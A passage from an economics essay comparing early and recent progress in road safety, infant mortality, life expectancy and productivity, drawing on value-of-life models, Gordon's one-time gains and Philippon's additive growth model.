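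For the same distance travelled, the higher value that richer people place on safety does not make up for the smaller reduction in risk. The two gains would be equal in dollars only if the elasticity were about 2.7, which is higher than any of the estimates above. If the recent period ends in 2019, before the pandemic, an elasticity of about 2.2 would make them equal, which is within the range for Taiwan. As a share of income, the early gain was larger still, about 25 times the recent one even with an elasticity of 1.7.

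The result changes if the calculation uses the distances people actually drove. The early improvement then prevents about 44,300 deaths in 1940, and the recent one about 5,500 in 2020. With Costa and Kahn's elasticity of 1.7, the early gain was worth about $250 a year to the average American of 1940, and the recent one about $190 a year to the average American of 2020. If the recent period ends in 2019 instead, its gain rises to more than $450. The recent improvement may therefore have been worth more in dollars than the early one, although it cut the risk per mile by far less.

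I would not rely too heavily on that result. Costa and Kahn's direct estimate for 1940 is about $1 million in 1990 dollars, or about $2 million in 2020 dollars. Comparing it with the department's $11.6 million implies an elasticity of only about 1.1 over the eighty years. The early gain is then worth about $660 a year per person, more than the recent one with either end date. This contradicts the result, but it is only a rough check because the two values come from different methods.

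For deaths from all causes, the higher value placed on life in the later period more than makes up for the smaller improvement. Costa and Kahn calculate that the American death rate, adjusted for the age of the population, fell 2.2 times as much between 1920 and 1940 as between 1980 and 2000. At a constant value of life, the early fall was worth about twice as much as the later one. When the value of life rises as they estimate, the early fall was worth about $2,900 a year per person and the later fall between $8,700 and $11,700, in 1990 dollars. An elasticity of 1 is enough to put the later period ahead. They count a death at any age equally, which matters because many of the early gains were among infants. The road figures are harder to reverse because the fall in deaths per mile shrank by a factor of 77 instead of 2.2.

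### Why richer people might spend more on safety

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, published in 2007, set out a reason for the value of life to rise faster than income. In their simplest model a person lives x years and consumes an amount c each year. Lifetime utility, or wellbeing, is x × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of one year. The person divides a fixed income between consumption and health spending, h, and more health spending means a longer life. Utility takes the form

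u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ measures how quickly marginal utility, the benefit of a little more consumption, falls as consumption rises. The constant b reflects the value of being alive at all, and death has a utility of zero.

If γ = 2 and b = 4, then u(c) = 4 − 1/c. When consumption doubles from 1 to 2, the utility of a year rises from 3 to 3.5. When it doubles again, utility rises only to 3.75. Extra consumption adds less and less utility, while an extra year of life adds slightly more after each doubling. The money value of a year is its utility divided by the marginal utility of consumption. This value is 3 at the start, 14 after one doubling and 60 after two, so it rises twentyfold while consumption quadruples.

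People do best when the ratio of health spending to consumption satisfies

h ÷ c = (elasticity of life expectancy) ÷ (elasticity of utility)

The first elasticity is the percentage by which 1 per cent more health spending lengthens life. The second is the percentage by which 1 per cent more consumption raises the utility of a year. In the example, the second falls from 1/3 to 1/7 to 1/15. The best share of income to spend on health therefore rises, unless the first elasticity falls equally fast.

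Hall and Jones then built a fuller model with different ages and improving medical technology, and fitted it to American data. Health spending rose from 5.2 per cent of total spending in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. With γ at 2, the best share to spend on health exceeds 30 per cent by 2050, and across all their versions it ranges from 23 to 45 per cent. With γ at 1.01, the best share slowly declines.

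In their model, it is worth spending more on medicine even as saving lives becomes more expensive, because people's willingness to pay for extra years grows faster than the cost. They estimate that saving one more life among people in their early forties cost $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, in 2000 dollars. Life expectancy in the model reaches only about 81.5 years by 2050, four years less than if it had kept to its trend since 1950. Returns can therefore diminish steeply while each further gain still brings large benefits, at least as buyers would value them.

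The main evidence against the model is that, among individuals in the United States, health spending rises less than proportionally with income, while the model predicts a more than proportional rise. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits people's choices and may hide the effect. Their model also leaves out deaths from accidents, so applying it to roads extends their work.

### When slower consumption growth is the best choice

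Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, applied the same reasoning to research. Some new ideas raise consumption, some save lives and some cost lives, so a society has to choose how much growth it wants and of what kind. The version of the paper from Jones (2013) begins with a model he calls Russian roulette. Each generation can stop research and keep its present consumption, or it can continue. Continuing raises consumption by a share g, but there is a small probability π of a disaster that kills everyone. Research is worth the risk, approximately, if

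g > [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)]

where u′(c) is marginal utility. The last bracket is the value of a period of life as a multiple of consumption. Suppose that research raises consumption by 2 per cent and carries a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster. It is then worthwhile as long as life is worth less than about 20 times consumption. With the utility function from the example, 4 − 1/c, people reach that point when consumption is a little over five times its starting level, and the best choice is to stop. If γ is below 1, the multiple settles at a constant, and growth can continue for ever.

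A second model adds research that saves lives. Scientists and workers divide their time between consumption goods and life-saving goods, and 1 per cent more life-saving goods per person cuts the death rate by β per cent. Two things then happen as the society gets richer. Fewer deaths remain to prevent, which makes life-saving work less valuable, but each life is worth more relative to consumption. The second effect wins if

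γ > 1 + β

When this holds, the best plan moves an ever larger share of scientists and workers into saving lives. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could. Jones uses trends in death rates and health spending to put β between about 0.10 and 0.29, so γ would have to exceed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for the condition to hold.

The slowdown can be large. In the long run, consumption grows at the following fraction of its feasible pace:

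[1 + β(1 + k)] ÷ [1 + (γ − 1)(1 + k)]

where k is the long-run growth of income per person divided by the growth of population. With β at 0.25, γ at 2 and k at 1, the fraction is one half, so a country that could raise consumption by 2 per cent a year would do best to raise it by 1 per cent. Jones's other plausible values give fractions between 0.33 and 0.79. GDP does not slow down in the long run, because it includes the life-saving goods.

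This is the reverse of the argument from diminishing gains, in which a low risk leaves little to gain from more safety. In Jones's model, people can put more and more effort into reducing a risk that is already low, and they choose to accept slow growth in other consumption as a result.

Research has shifted toward health, as the model predicts. The share of American research spending that went to health rose from around 7 per cent in 1960 to more than 25 per cent in 2006, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, NBER (2013). Jones also finds that health consumption per person grew by 4.67 per cent a year between 1950 and 2009, while other consumption grew by 1.84 per cent. He presents these figures as suggestive, since other causes could have raised health spending and, as a result, health research. Health spending is also a poor measure of life-saving spending,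 because it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer highways.

The American road death rate barely fell after 2010, which fits the theory badly. If richer societies want safety more, the United States should have been eager to copy the countries that already had much lower death rates. But the theory describes what a society ought to choose if it weighs everyone's interests, and politics may lead to a different choice.

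The condition on γ is also uncertain. Jones notes that studies of investment and labour supply mostly put γ above 1, but some studies of how people spread their spending over time suggest it is below 1. The elasticity of the value of life should show which is right, because in these models it is close to γ when γ is above 1. Costa and Kahn's estimates support Jones. Versions of the model with γ below 1 imply an elasticity of about 1, so Viscusi and Aldy's estimate of 0.5 to 0.6 is too low even for those.

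### Dollars and wellbeing

The price people put on safety can rise by much more than the good it does them. In the example with γ at 2, a fivefold rise in consumption raises the money value of a year of life about 32 times, but it raises the utility of that year by only 27 per cent. Almost all of the increase in money value occurs because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Measured in utility, the 1920–40 gain over 600,000 miles would be about 61 times the recent one, not far below the original 77. Dollar values are the right guide to how much a society should spend on safety today, but they exaggerate how much more people benefit from it than their great-grandparents did.

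In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell disputes the assumption behind that calculation. The standard model treats utility as a fixed function of total consumption, but people today can buy things that did not exist before. Trammell argues that enough of the goods available in London in 2025 could make someone better off than any quantity of the goods available there in 1500. New products give people more ways to spend money, so its marginal utility need not fall quickly as they get richer.

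Trammell tests this by combining Costa and Kahn's values with interest rates, which indicate how fast savers expected the marginal utility of money to fall. If the price of a life rose much faster than marginal utility fell, the utility of living must have risen. He calculates that it more than tripled for young American men between 1950 and 1980, whereas a conventional calculation from consumption gives a rise of 29 per cent. He lists other possible explanations, including that people became more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to the quality of life, or changed their beliefs about how dangerous some jobs were. He also accepts that the value of life may have risen more slowly than Costa and Kahn found.

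If Trammell is right, preventing a death today does more for wellbeing than the standard model implies, though a tripling is still far short of 77. But his argument weakens Jones's prediction that richer societies will care more and more about safety. New products could make extra money so useful that people become less willing to give it up for a lower risk, and the value of a statistical life would then fall even as life improved.

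## From road safety to living standards: gains that can happen only once

Road safety is a small part of life, so its slow progress since 2000 is evidence about living standards only if many other measures have slowed in the same way. The economist Robert Gordon has made the best-known case that they have, arguing that many of the great improvements in American life between 1870 and 1970 could happen only once.

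### Gordon's one-time gains

Gordon traces these improvements to inventions made between 1870 and 1900, above all electricity, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* he calls these inventions the second industrial revolution and estimates that they took about a hundred years to have their full effect.

| Improvement | Before | After |
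|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | Horse-drawn streetcars at 6 mph, trains between cities at 25 mph (1870) | Boeing 707 at 550 mph (1958) |
| Water | Carried into the house by hand | Running water and indoor plumbing in cities (1890–1930) |
| Indoor temperature | Freezing in winter, stifling in summer (1870) | 72°F all year (by about 1970) |
| Where Americans live | 75% rural | 80% urban |

The average housewife in North Carolina in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Running water ended that work, a gain that can't be repeated. By Gordon's count, 87 per cent of jobs could be classed as unpleasant in 1870 and 22 per cent in 2010. Even if all the remaining unpleasant jobs disappeared, the share would fall by only about a third as much as it already has.

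He argues that Americans had most of these benefits by 1970. Later changes were mostly refinements, such as ring roads around cities and central air conditioning in place of window units. He thinks this is the main reason productivity grew more slowly afterwards. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, adds that progress since 1970 has been fast only in the narrow area of entertainment, communication and information processing.

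Gordon expects invention to continue. He recalls several pessimistic forecasts that failed, including an 1876 Western Union memo that dismissed the telephone, and he expects driverless cars and progress against cancer. But he claims that such inventions will improve life more slowly than plumbing and electricity did.

He illustrates it by asking audiences to choose between two bundles. The first has running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, but nothing invented since. The second has every invention of the following decade, including Facebook and the iPad, but people must carry their water in and their waste out. Audiences usually laugh because the first is so obviously better.

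The choice shows that plumbing matters more than ten years of electronics, but it is not a fair test of whether progress has slowed. It compares the whole benefit of plumbing, which American cities took about forty years to install, with the benefit of a single decade of electronics. A fairer test would compare what a household gained in one decade around 1900 with what it gained in a recent decade.

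### Complete, close to a limit, or stalled

One-time gains stop for different reasons, and the reason determines whether progress could start again. Running water stops spreading once every home has it, and then only its price and quality can improve. Indoor temperature has a best value, so people whose house stays at 72°F all year gain nothing from making it warmer or cooler. In both cases Gordon is right that the gain cannot happen again.

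A death rate falling towards zero always has further to fall, and it can keep falling in percentage terms for decades, as the airline death rate has.

Aircraft speed has stalled well short of any physical limit. Airliners now fly slightly slower than in 1958, which Gordon attributes to airlines wanting to save fuel. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound until 2003, so the obstacle is cost, which a better engine or cheaper fuel could reduce. But the full gain from 6 mph to 550 mph cannot be repeated. It multiplied speed by about 90, and doing that again would mean travelling at 50,000 mph, nearly three times as fast as a satellite in low orbit.

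The benefit of speed is also closer to its limit than speed itself is. A 2,500-mile journey took 100 hours at the speed of an 1870 train and takes about four and a half hours at the speed of a Boeing 707. Doubling the speed again would save a little over two hours. Speed has no nearby limit, but further increases can bring little more benefit, because travel time cannot fall below zero and more than 95 per cent of the possible saving has already happened.

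American road deaths since 2010 look more like a stall than a limit, because other rich countries have gone much lower.

### Infant mortality

Infant mortality, the number of babies per 1,000 births who die before their first birthday, is the closest parallel to the road death rate. *U.S. Infant Mortality, 1851/54*, an unofficial copy of the historical series, provides the table's figures for 1920 and 1940, and CDC's *Infant mortality rates, by race* provides those for 1950 and 1970. *Infant mortality in the U.S. fell to an all-time low in 2025* (Stobbe, 2026) provides the last two, but dates the earlier one only as "three decades ago".

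| Period | Rate at start | Rate at end | Absolute fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–40 | 85.8 | 47.0 | 38.8 | 3.0% |
| 1940–50 | 47.0 | 29.2 | 17.8 | 4.8% |
| 1950–70 | 29.2 | 20.0 | 9.2 | 1.9% |
| 1970 to about 1995 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 3.9% |
| About 1995 to 2025 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.1% |

Ending every infant death in America today would lower the infant mortality rate by 5.4 deaths per 1,000 live births, about a seventh of the fall between 1920 and 1940. It would add only about 0.4 years to average life expectancy. In absolute terms, infant mortality clearly supports the argument from diminishing gains.

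Infant mortality supports the argument much less when its decline is measured in percentage terms. The rate fell by 2.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 2.4 per cent a year, from a far lower level, between 1970 and 2025. Gordon writes that infant mortality fell from 22 per cent in 1890 to less than 1 per cent after 1950. This makes the early progress look more complete than it was, because the rate was still 2.9 per cent in 1950 and 2.0 per cent in 1970.

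The slow progress since the 1990s doesn't mean that American infant mortality has reached a floor either. In 2022 the American rate was nearly twice that of Italy, Japan, Spain and Sweden. The Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan, 2024* put a newborn boy's risk of dying within a year at 1.8 per 1,000, about a third of the American rate. Among the states, the 2024 rate ranged from just under 3 per 1,000 in New Hampshire to 9.65 in Mississippi. Experts attribute the United States' poor position partly to poverty and inadequate prenatal care.

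New medicine still seems to help. The rate rose from a low of 5.42 in 2020 to 5.61 in 2023, according to USAFacts' *What is the US infant mortality rate?*, partly because of a rebound in flu and RSV, a respiratory virus. In 2023 health officials began recommending an RSV antibody injection for babies and an RSV vaccine for pregnant women. The rate has fallen in both years since, and an expert at the March of Dimes, a charity for mothers and babies, thought these measures had probably contributed to the 2024 decline.

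### Life expectancy and the dispute over its limit

American life expectancy rose by 3.8 years a decade in the first half of the twentieth century and has risen by about 1.8 years a decade since 1950 (Cowen and Southwood, 2019, *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*). Unlike a death rate, which cannot fall below zero, life expectancy has no limit by definition, but ageing could impose one in practice. Saving a baby adds about eighty years of life, while saving an 85-year-old adds only a few, because another illness is likely to follow soon. As more of the remaining deaths occur in old age, each death prevented adds fewer years.

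The most recent American stall happened well before any such limit. Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The US life expectancy rebound* that life expectancy rose by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019, to 78.8. They attribute the stall to drug overdoses and a pause in the decline of heart disease. Life expectancy then dropped to 76.4 in 2021 and reached a record 79.0 in 2024. They describe most of this rise as recovery from the pandemic, though death rates from cancer and respiratory disease fell below their 2019 levels. Tsai (2026) reports in *Provisional Data* that the overall death rate fell another 4.6 per cent in 2025, to a record low of 689.2 per 100,000 people.

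Life expectancy is years higher in some other countries. In 2025 it was 87.33 years for Japanese women and 81.35 for Japanese men, while Swedish men had the highest male life expectancy, at 82.52, according to The Star's *Women top last year’s global life expectancy rankings* (2026). The best test for a limit is whether progress has slowed in countries like these.

S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health in Chicago, and his colleagues found in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had shrunk considerably since 1990 in the eight countries where it was highest in 2019. They called radical life extension implausible in this century. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) adds that average life expectancy rose over the period they studied but maximum lifespan did not. According to TIME, Olshansky attributes the slowdown to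 clean water, vaccines, drugs and surgery having already provided most of the benefit they can. He thinks much longer lives would require treatments that slow ageing itself, so his forecast depends on whether anyone invents them.

The opposing view goes back to Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, who observed in 2002 that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by three months a year for 160 years. They saw no sign of a limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tested the two views on 450 regions of Western Europe. The table shows how many days of life expectancy the best and worst tenths of regions gained each year.

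| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Lowest life expectancy | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Gains in life expectancy slowed most in the regions furthest behind, whereas a limit on human lifespan should have slowed the leading regions most. Some of the lagging regions' earlier gains came from catching up, especially in eastern Germany, but by the 2010s they were gaining less than the leaders while still well behind them. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, too young for such a limit to matter. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* also points to ordinary illness. Progress slowed after 2011 in every country it covers except Norway, as improvements in heart disease, cancer, blood pressure and cholesterol weakened and people got heavier.

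Bonnet and colleagues call the gains in the leading regions remarkably stable, but that description fits men better than women. Women's life expectancy in those regions rose by 66 days a year in the 2000s and by 44 in the 2010s, and the later figure is about half the pace that Oeppen and Vaupel described. Olshansky seems right that gains have slowed even among the leaders, but a limit to life expectancy is a poor explanation for most of the slowdown across Europe.

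The best evidence for diminishing gains comes from following people born in the same year. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) did this for 23 rich countries in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. In the leading countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, many of whom are still alive, six forecasting methods give a gain of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. The table breaks down the gain by age for Switzerland.

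| Age at which death rates fell | Years gained per birth year, 1900–38 | Years gained per birth year, 1939–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.20 |

More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains in survival among children under five, which are measured from recorded deaths rather than forecasts. So few young children now die that further reductions can add little to life expectancy. Gains from people over 60 barely changed. Some of the forecasting methods were too pessimistic when Andrade and colleagues tested them on people born between 1919 and 1938, but the errors were too small to explain the whole slowdown. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain would be only 0.32 years. Andrade and colleagues take no position on whether a biological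 limit exists.

### The wider case for a slowdown

Beyond health, Cowen and Southwood find slower progress in productivity, the quality of patents, crop yields and computer chips. Yields of the main crops grow by about 0.9 to 1.6 per cent a year. Yields stagnated, collapsed or never improved between 1961 and 2008 in 24 to 39 per cent of the areas growing maize, rice, wheat or soybeans. Chip makers used to introduce a new generation of technology every two years, but after 2014 the interval was closer to four.

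These examples are stronger evidence that progress has slowed than they are for the argument from diminishing gains. Neither crop yields nor chips were close to a limit like zero deaths, so something else must have slowed them, perhaps the growing difficulty of research. Cowen and Southwood also suspect that science has become too bureaucratic, a problem that reforms could fix.

One of their explanations does fit the argument. A few inventions, such as machines powered by fossil fuels, make many others possible, and progress slows once people have found most of the uses. They suggest that after a country has switched from horses to cars, making the cars safer matters less than the switch did. They add that total gains look much better than average gains per person, because each new invention now reaches far more people.

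The economist Scott Sumner made a more personal case on Econlib in 2015. His grandmother was born in small-town Wisconsin in 1890, in a home that probably had no indoor plumbing, electric light, telephone or car. By the time she died, in the week of the first moon landing, she had seen jet travel, computers and antibiotics. Sumner was about to turn 60. All of these already existed when he was born, and he could add only the internet and mobile phones to the list.

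Sumner's comparison is uneven because he judges his grandmother's childhood by what her home contained and his own by which technologies already existed. Gordon dates the Boeing 707 to 1958 and the first commercial uses of computers to around 1960, so few Americans had benefited from either when Sumner was born. Much of the gain from cheap flights and personal computers therefore came during his lifetime rather than hers.

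Sumner's readers objected instead that "the internet" is one item on the list only because it has a short name. One wrote that he would give up everything else on the list except antibiotics before the internet. Another pointed out that many Indians seem to get mobile phones before indoor plumbing. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a household can buy a phone but can't build the pipes and sewers that plumbing needs on its own. A reader who agreed with Sumner suggested that someone frozen in 1965 would cope well in 2015, but that someone born in 1905 who woke up in 1955 might not.

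### Old measures and new goods

People start to measure a problem when it is serious. Infant deaths and road deaths have long records because they were once so common, and a problem that was severe in 1920 had a lot of room to improve. A list of such measures will therefore tend to show large early gains and small late ones, even if total progress is steady. The list omits goods that did not exist in 1920 and problems that became serious later.

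Many of the measures that are important today are nowhere near zero. Drug overdoses, for example, killed 79,384 Americans in 2024, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). That is about twice as many as died on the roads and about four times as many as died in infancy. The overdose death rate fell by 26 per cent that year, though mostly back towards its 2019 level.

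Cowen and Southwood make a similar point about research. Nobody can compare today's work on social networks with that of the 1960s, so comparisons over long periods may select the fields where progress is slowest, like noticing the decline of Baroque music but missing the rise of rock and rap. They answer that growth in the whole economy has slowed too, so the new fields have not made up for the old ones. This answer depends on the accuracy of the economic statistics.

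Those statistics miss some improvements in quality, and so do simple counts. The share of homes with a telephone cannot rise above 100 per cent, even if telephones can also take photographs, show maps and hold books. Gordon's classification of jobs has the same weakness, as he acknowledges. It counts farming as unpleasant whether the farmer walks behind a horse-drawn plough or sits in an air-conditioned tractor that steers itself.

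But unmeasured gains in quality are evidence against a slowdown only if the statistics miss more now than they used to. Gordon argues that the official figures missed more before 1970, when they left out most of the value of clean water, indoor bathrooms and lower infant mortality. The American consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936, whereas after the war statisticians adjusted it carefully for improvements in new models. Cowen and Southwood add that the price of penicillin never reflected the lives it saved.

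### Adding up the dimensions

If an index of living standards combines several measures, its growth is approximately

total growth = (w₁ × g₁) + (w₂ × g₂) + …

where g is the yearly growth of each measure and w is its weight, meaning its share of importance. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose that living standards consist only of home comfort and communication, weighted equally. Comfort improves by 4 per cent a year until every house has plumbing and heating, and then stops improving. Communication improves by 2 per cent a year throughout. Living standards then grow by 3 per cent a year at first (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) and by 1 per cent a year afterwards (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2).

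| Weights after comfort stops improving | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort 0.5, communication 0.5 | 3% | 1% |
| Comfort 0.2, communication 0.8 | 3% | 1.6% |
| Comfort 0.8, communication 0.2 | 3% | 0.4% |

With fixed weights, total growth drops once and then stays at 1 per cent. It would fall further only if more measures reached their limits or if improvement in communication also slowed. To keep total growth at 3 per cent, communication would have to improve by 6 per cent a year.

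The weights may well shift, but they can shift either way. When people have all the comfort they want, they may care more about improvements elsewhere. If the weight on communication rises to 0.8, total growth is 1.6 per cent, and communication would need to improve by only 3.75 per cent a year to restore the old pace. But spending can also move towards things that hardly improve, as in the last row of the table. Gordon cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who notes that services make up 80 per cent of the American economy and that many of them, such as cooking, cleaning and serving food, have barely changed for centuries.

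Gordon and his critics agree that communication and entertainment have improved quickly. Much of their disagreement is about how much weight to give those improvements. Cowen and Southwood put the technology sector at 7.7 per cent of the American economy in 2004. At that weight, products that get 10 per cent better every year add about 0.8 percentage points to total growth. If the weight were 30 per cent instead, to reflect how many waking hours people spend on screens, the same improvement would add 3 points. Time is a doubtful measure of value, since a minute with a doctor can matter more than an evening of television. Measuring value by spending leaves out free services, but one estimate that Cowen and Southwood cite values these at only $106 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of GDP.

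The weights also explain why a steady percentage fall in a death rate cannot keep adding the same amount to living standards. A 10% cut in infant mortality saved 8.6 babies per 1,000 births in 1920 and would save about 0.5 now. If the index uses the percentage fall, the weight on infant mortality has to shrink as deaths become rare. If it uses the share of babies who survive, the weight can stay the same, but that share grows more slowly. Either way, infant survival now contributes much less to total growth than it did a century ago. Whether total growth slows depends on whether other measures, including new ones, gain enough weight or improve fast enough to make up for this.

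### Harms created by new technology

Road deaths are an awkward example of early progress because cars created the problem. Motor vehicle crashes killed 36 people in the United States in 1900 and 12,155 in 1920, so part of the improvement between 1920 and 1940 reduced a harm that had hardly existed a generation earlier. Deaths per mile driven reflect that improvement but not the harm of introducing cars, because the rate cannot be calculated for a time before people drove. Deaths per person, which were still rising between 1920 and 1940, include that harm.

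The fair comparison for early cars is with the trains and horses they replaced, which were also dangerous. Gordon reports that railways killed 13,000 people in 1900, or about 17 per 100,000 Americans, a higher rate than on the roads in 2020. Horses left between 5 and 10 tons of manure a day on each square mile of city, and the disease it spread declined as motor vehicles replaced horses.

Other technologies have followed the same course. Cowen and Southwood mention that coal raised British output but shortened lives in the places that burned it. When a later invention removes such a harm, a chart that starts when the harm was at its worst will show rapid progress. The chart would show no such improvement if the original invention had been safe from the start, even though people would have been better off.

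## Whether productivity growth is slowing or adding equal steps

A death rate's decline might slow because the rate can't fall below zero, but output per unit of labour and capital has no upper limit. Even so, its yearly percentage growth in the United States was more than a third lower between 2000 and 2020 than between 1920 and 1940. As with road deaths, whether that is a slowdown depends on whether gains are measured in percentages or absolute amounts, but this time the percentage gains shrink while the absolute gains stay about the same.

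### How economists calculate total factor productivity

Total factor productivity is output divided by a combined measure of the labour and capital that produced it. If a bakery uses 10 per cent more ovens and 10 per cent more hours of work but bakes 12 per cent more bread, its total factor productivity has risen by almost 2 per cent. For a whole economy, economists usually assume that

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

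where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and α is about 0.3. They measure Y, K and L and solve for A, which is total factor productivity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), American private businesses outside farming produced 2.6 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, using 1.7 per cent more labour and capital. After rounding, their productivity rose by 0.8 per cent.

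A is whatever the inputs don't explain, so it covers more than technology. It also rises, for example, when workers move to better-run firms or when larger production runs cut costs. A single year's change in productivity means little. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, productivity rose by 3.9 per cent in 2021 and fell by 1.1 per cent in 2022, though technology surely did not get worse that year.

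| Period | Growth in US total factor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–40 | 1.7–1.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% |
| 2000–07 | 1.3% |
| 2007–19 | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | 1.0% |
| 2000–20 | 0.8% |

The last row combines the Bureau's averages with the yearly changes, which imply a fall of somewhat under 1 per cent in 2020. The first row is much rougher, as it comes from straight lines that Philippon (2022) fitted in *Additive Growth* to a series beginning in 1890. With productivity in 1890 set at 1, the lines rise by 0.017 a year until 1933 and by 0.057 a year afterwards, so growth for 1920–40 is 1.7 per cent a year. But steps of 0.057 would bring the series only to about 6.6 by 2019, whereas Philippon reports a level of around 8. A later paper puts the step at about 0.07, which raises the estimate for 1920–40 to 1.9 per cent.

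The Bureau also subtracts the effect of a better-educated workforce, while Philippon leaves it in. Restoring it would raise the recent figures by about 0.3 percentage points, so the fair comparison is between 1.7–1.9 per cent a year before the war and about 1.1 per cent after 2000.

### Equal steps and shrinking percentages

On Philippon's scale, productivity rose by 0.6 to 0.7 between 1920 and 1940 and by 1.1 to 1.4 between 2000 and 2020, so the absolute gain was about twice as large in the later period. The road death rate, by contrast, fell 77 times as much in the earlier period.

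Suppose a death rate and a productivity index both start at 100. Every decade the death rate falls by 20 per cent and productivity rises by 20 points.

| Decade | Death rate | Fall in points | Fall in per cent | Productivity | Rise in points | Rise in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | – | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 120 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 20% | 140 | 20 | 16.7% |
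| 3 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 20% | 160 | 20 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 41.0 | 10.2 | 20% | 180 | 20 | 12.5% |

Progress appears to slow when safety is measured in points and productivity in percentages, but neither slows if the units are swapped. Percentages suit road safety because most devices remove a share of the remaining deaths. Using them for productivity assumes that a new idea normally multiplies what an economy can already do instead of adding to it. Growth theorists have made that assumption since the 1950s, and Philippon set out to test it.

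### Philippon's two models

The exponential model predicts that productivity in τ years will be

A × (1 + g)^τ

and the additive model predicts

A + b × τ

where A is productivity now, g is a constant percentage and b is a constant step. Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983, George and Daniela, who know American productivity only since 1947. George fits the exponential model and Daniela the additive one. Both models match the years up to 1983 about equally well, so the test is how they do afterwards. By 2019 productivity was close to Daniela's line and far below George's curve. George would have spent those decades looking for the cause of a slowdown that Daniela never saw.

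With productivity in 1947 set at 1, the step is 0.0245 a year. Growth is therefore 2.45 per cent at first, about 1.2 per cent after forty years, when the level has almost doubled, and 1 per cent after sixty. If productivity rises by equal steps, the familiar decline in percentage growth needs no further explanation.

A forecast from a single starting date could succeed by luck, so Philippon repeated the exercise for every year since 1900, updating the estimated trend each time. For the United States, the exponential model's typical error was 24 per cent larger than the additive model's when forecasting ten years ahead and 44 per cent larger at twenty. He did the same for 23 countries, using data from 1890 to 2019, and the additive model forecast better in all of them. Taiwan's productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, in something close to a straight line.

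Under the additive model, productivity growth has still slowed in some other rich countries. Measured against the American level of 1947, the yearly step in the euro area fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards, and in Japan it fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The American step rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.027, and Sweden's rose too. The end of catching up explains some of the drop in the euro area and Japan, but by Philippon's account not all of it, because both now add less each year than the United States.

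A single straight line doesn't fit the whole American record, because the step more than tripled around 1930. Philippon's best estimate of the date is 1933, though the change could have come at any time between the late 1920s and the Second World War. He attributes it to the spread of electric power and the internal combustion engine, the same inventions that Gordon credits with the great improvements before 1970. The years 1920–40, the better period in the road-safety comparison, therefore include the only acceleration that Philippon finds in 130 years of American data.

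For earlier centuries he uses British income per person as a rough stand-in for productivity. On the scale where 1890 is 1, it hardly grew until about 1650, then rose by 0.0014 a year until 1830 and by 0.0058 a year until the First World War. He suggests that such a break has a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that the new yearly step is proportional to the level of productivity at the time. If so, growth would look roughly exponential over several centuries, but most people would live through a long stretch of equal steps.

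Philippon also compares what the two models imply if the boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under the exponential model, productivity today would be 58 per cent higher, because every later invention would have multiplied a larger base. Under the additive model, it would be about 10 per cent higher. A better microscope may lead to new drugs, but Philippon argues that growth is exponential only if those drugs then help to build better microscopes, and so on indefinitely.

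### The Bayesian comparison of 2026

Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare the two models more formally in *Is Growth Additive?*. (Callum Jones is a Federal Reserve economist, not the Charles Jones who wrote on safety and growth.) They let the trend drift over time in both models, so that the growth rate in the exponential model could fall when productivity grew more slowly than expected. They then used each model to forecast the probabilities of different productivity levels ten years ahead. A model scored well if its forecast had given a high probability to what actually happened.

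They turned the scores into a weight between 0 and 1 for the additive model:

weight = p × e^(γD) ÷ [p × e^(γD) + (1 − p)]

where p is the initial belief in the additive model, D is its lead in total score and γ is a damping factor that stops a few odd years from deciding the matter. They set p at 0.1, which favours the exponential model nine to one, and γ at 0.25. With those settings a lead of 20 would raise the weight from 0.1 to 0.94.

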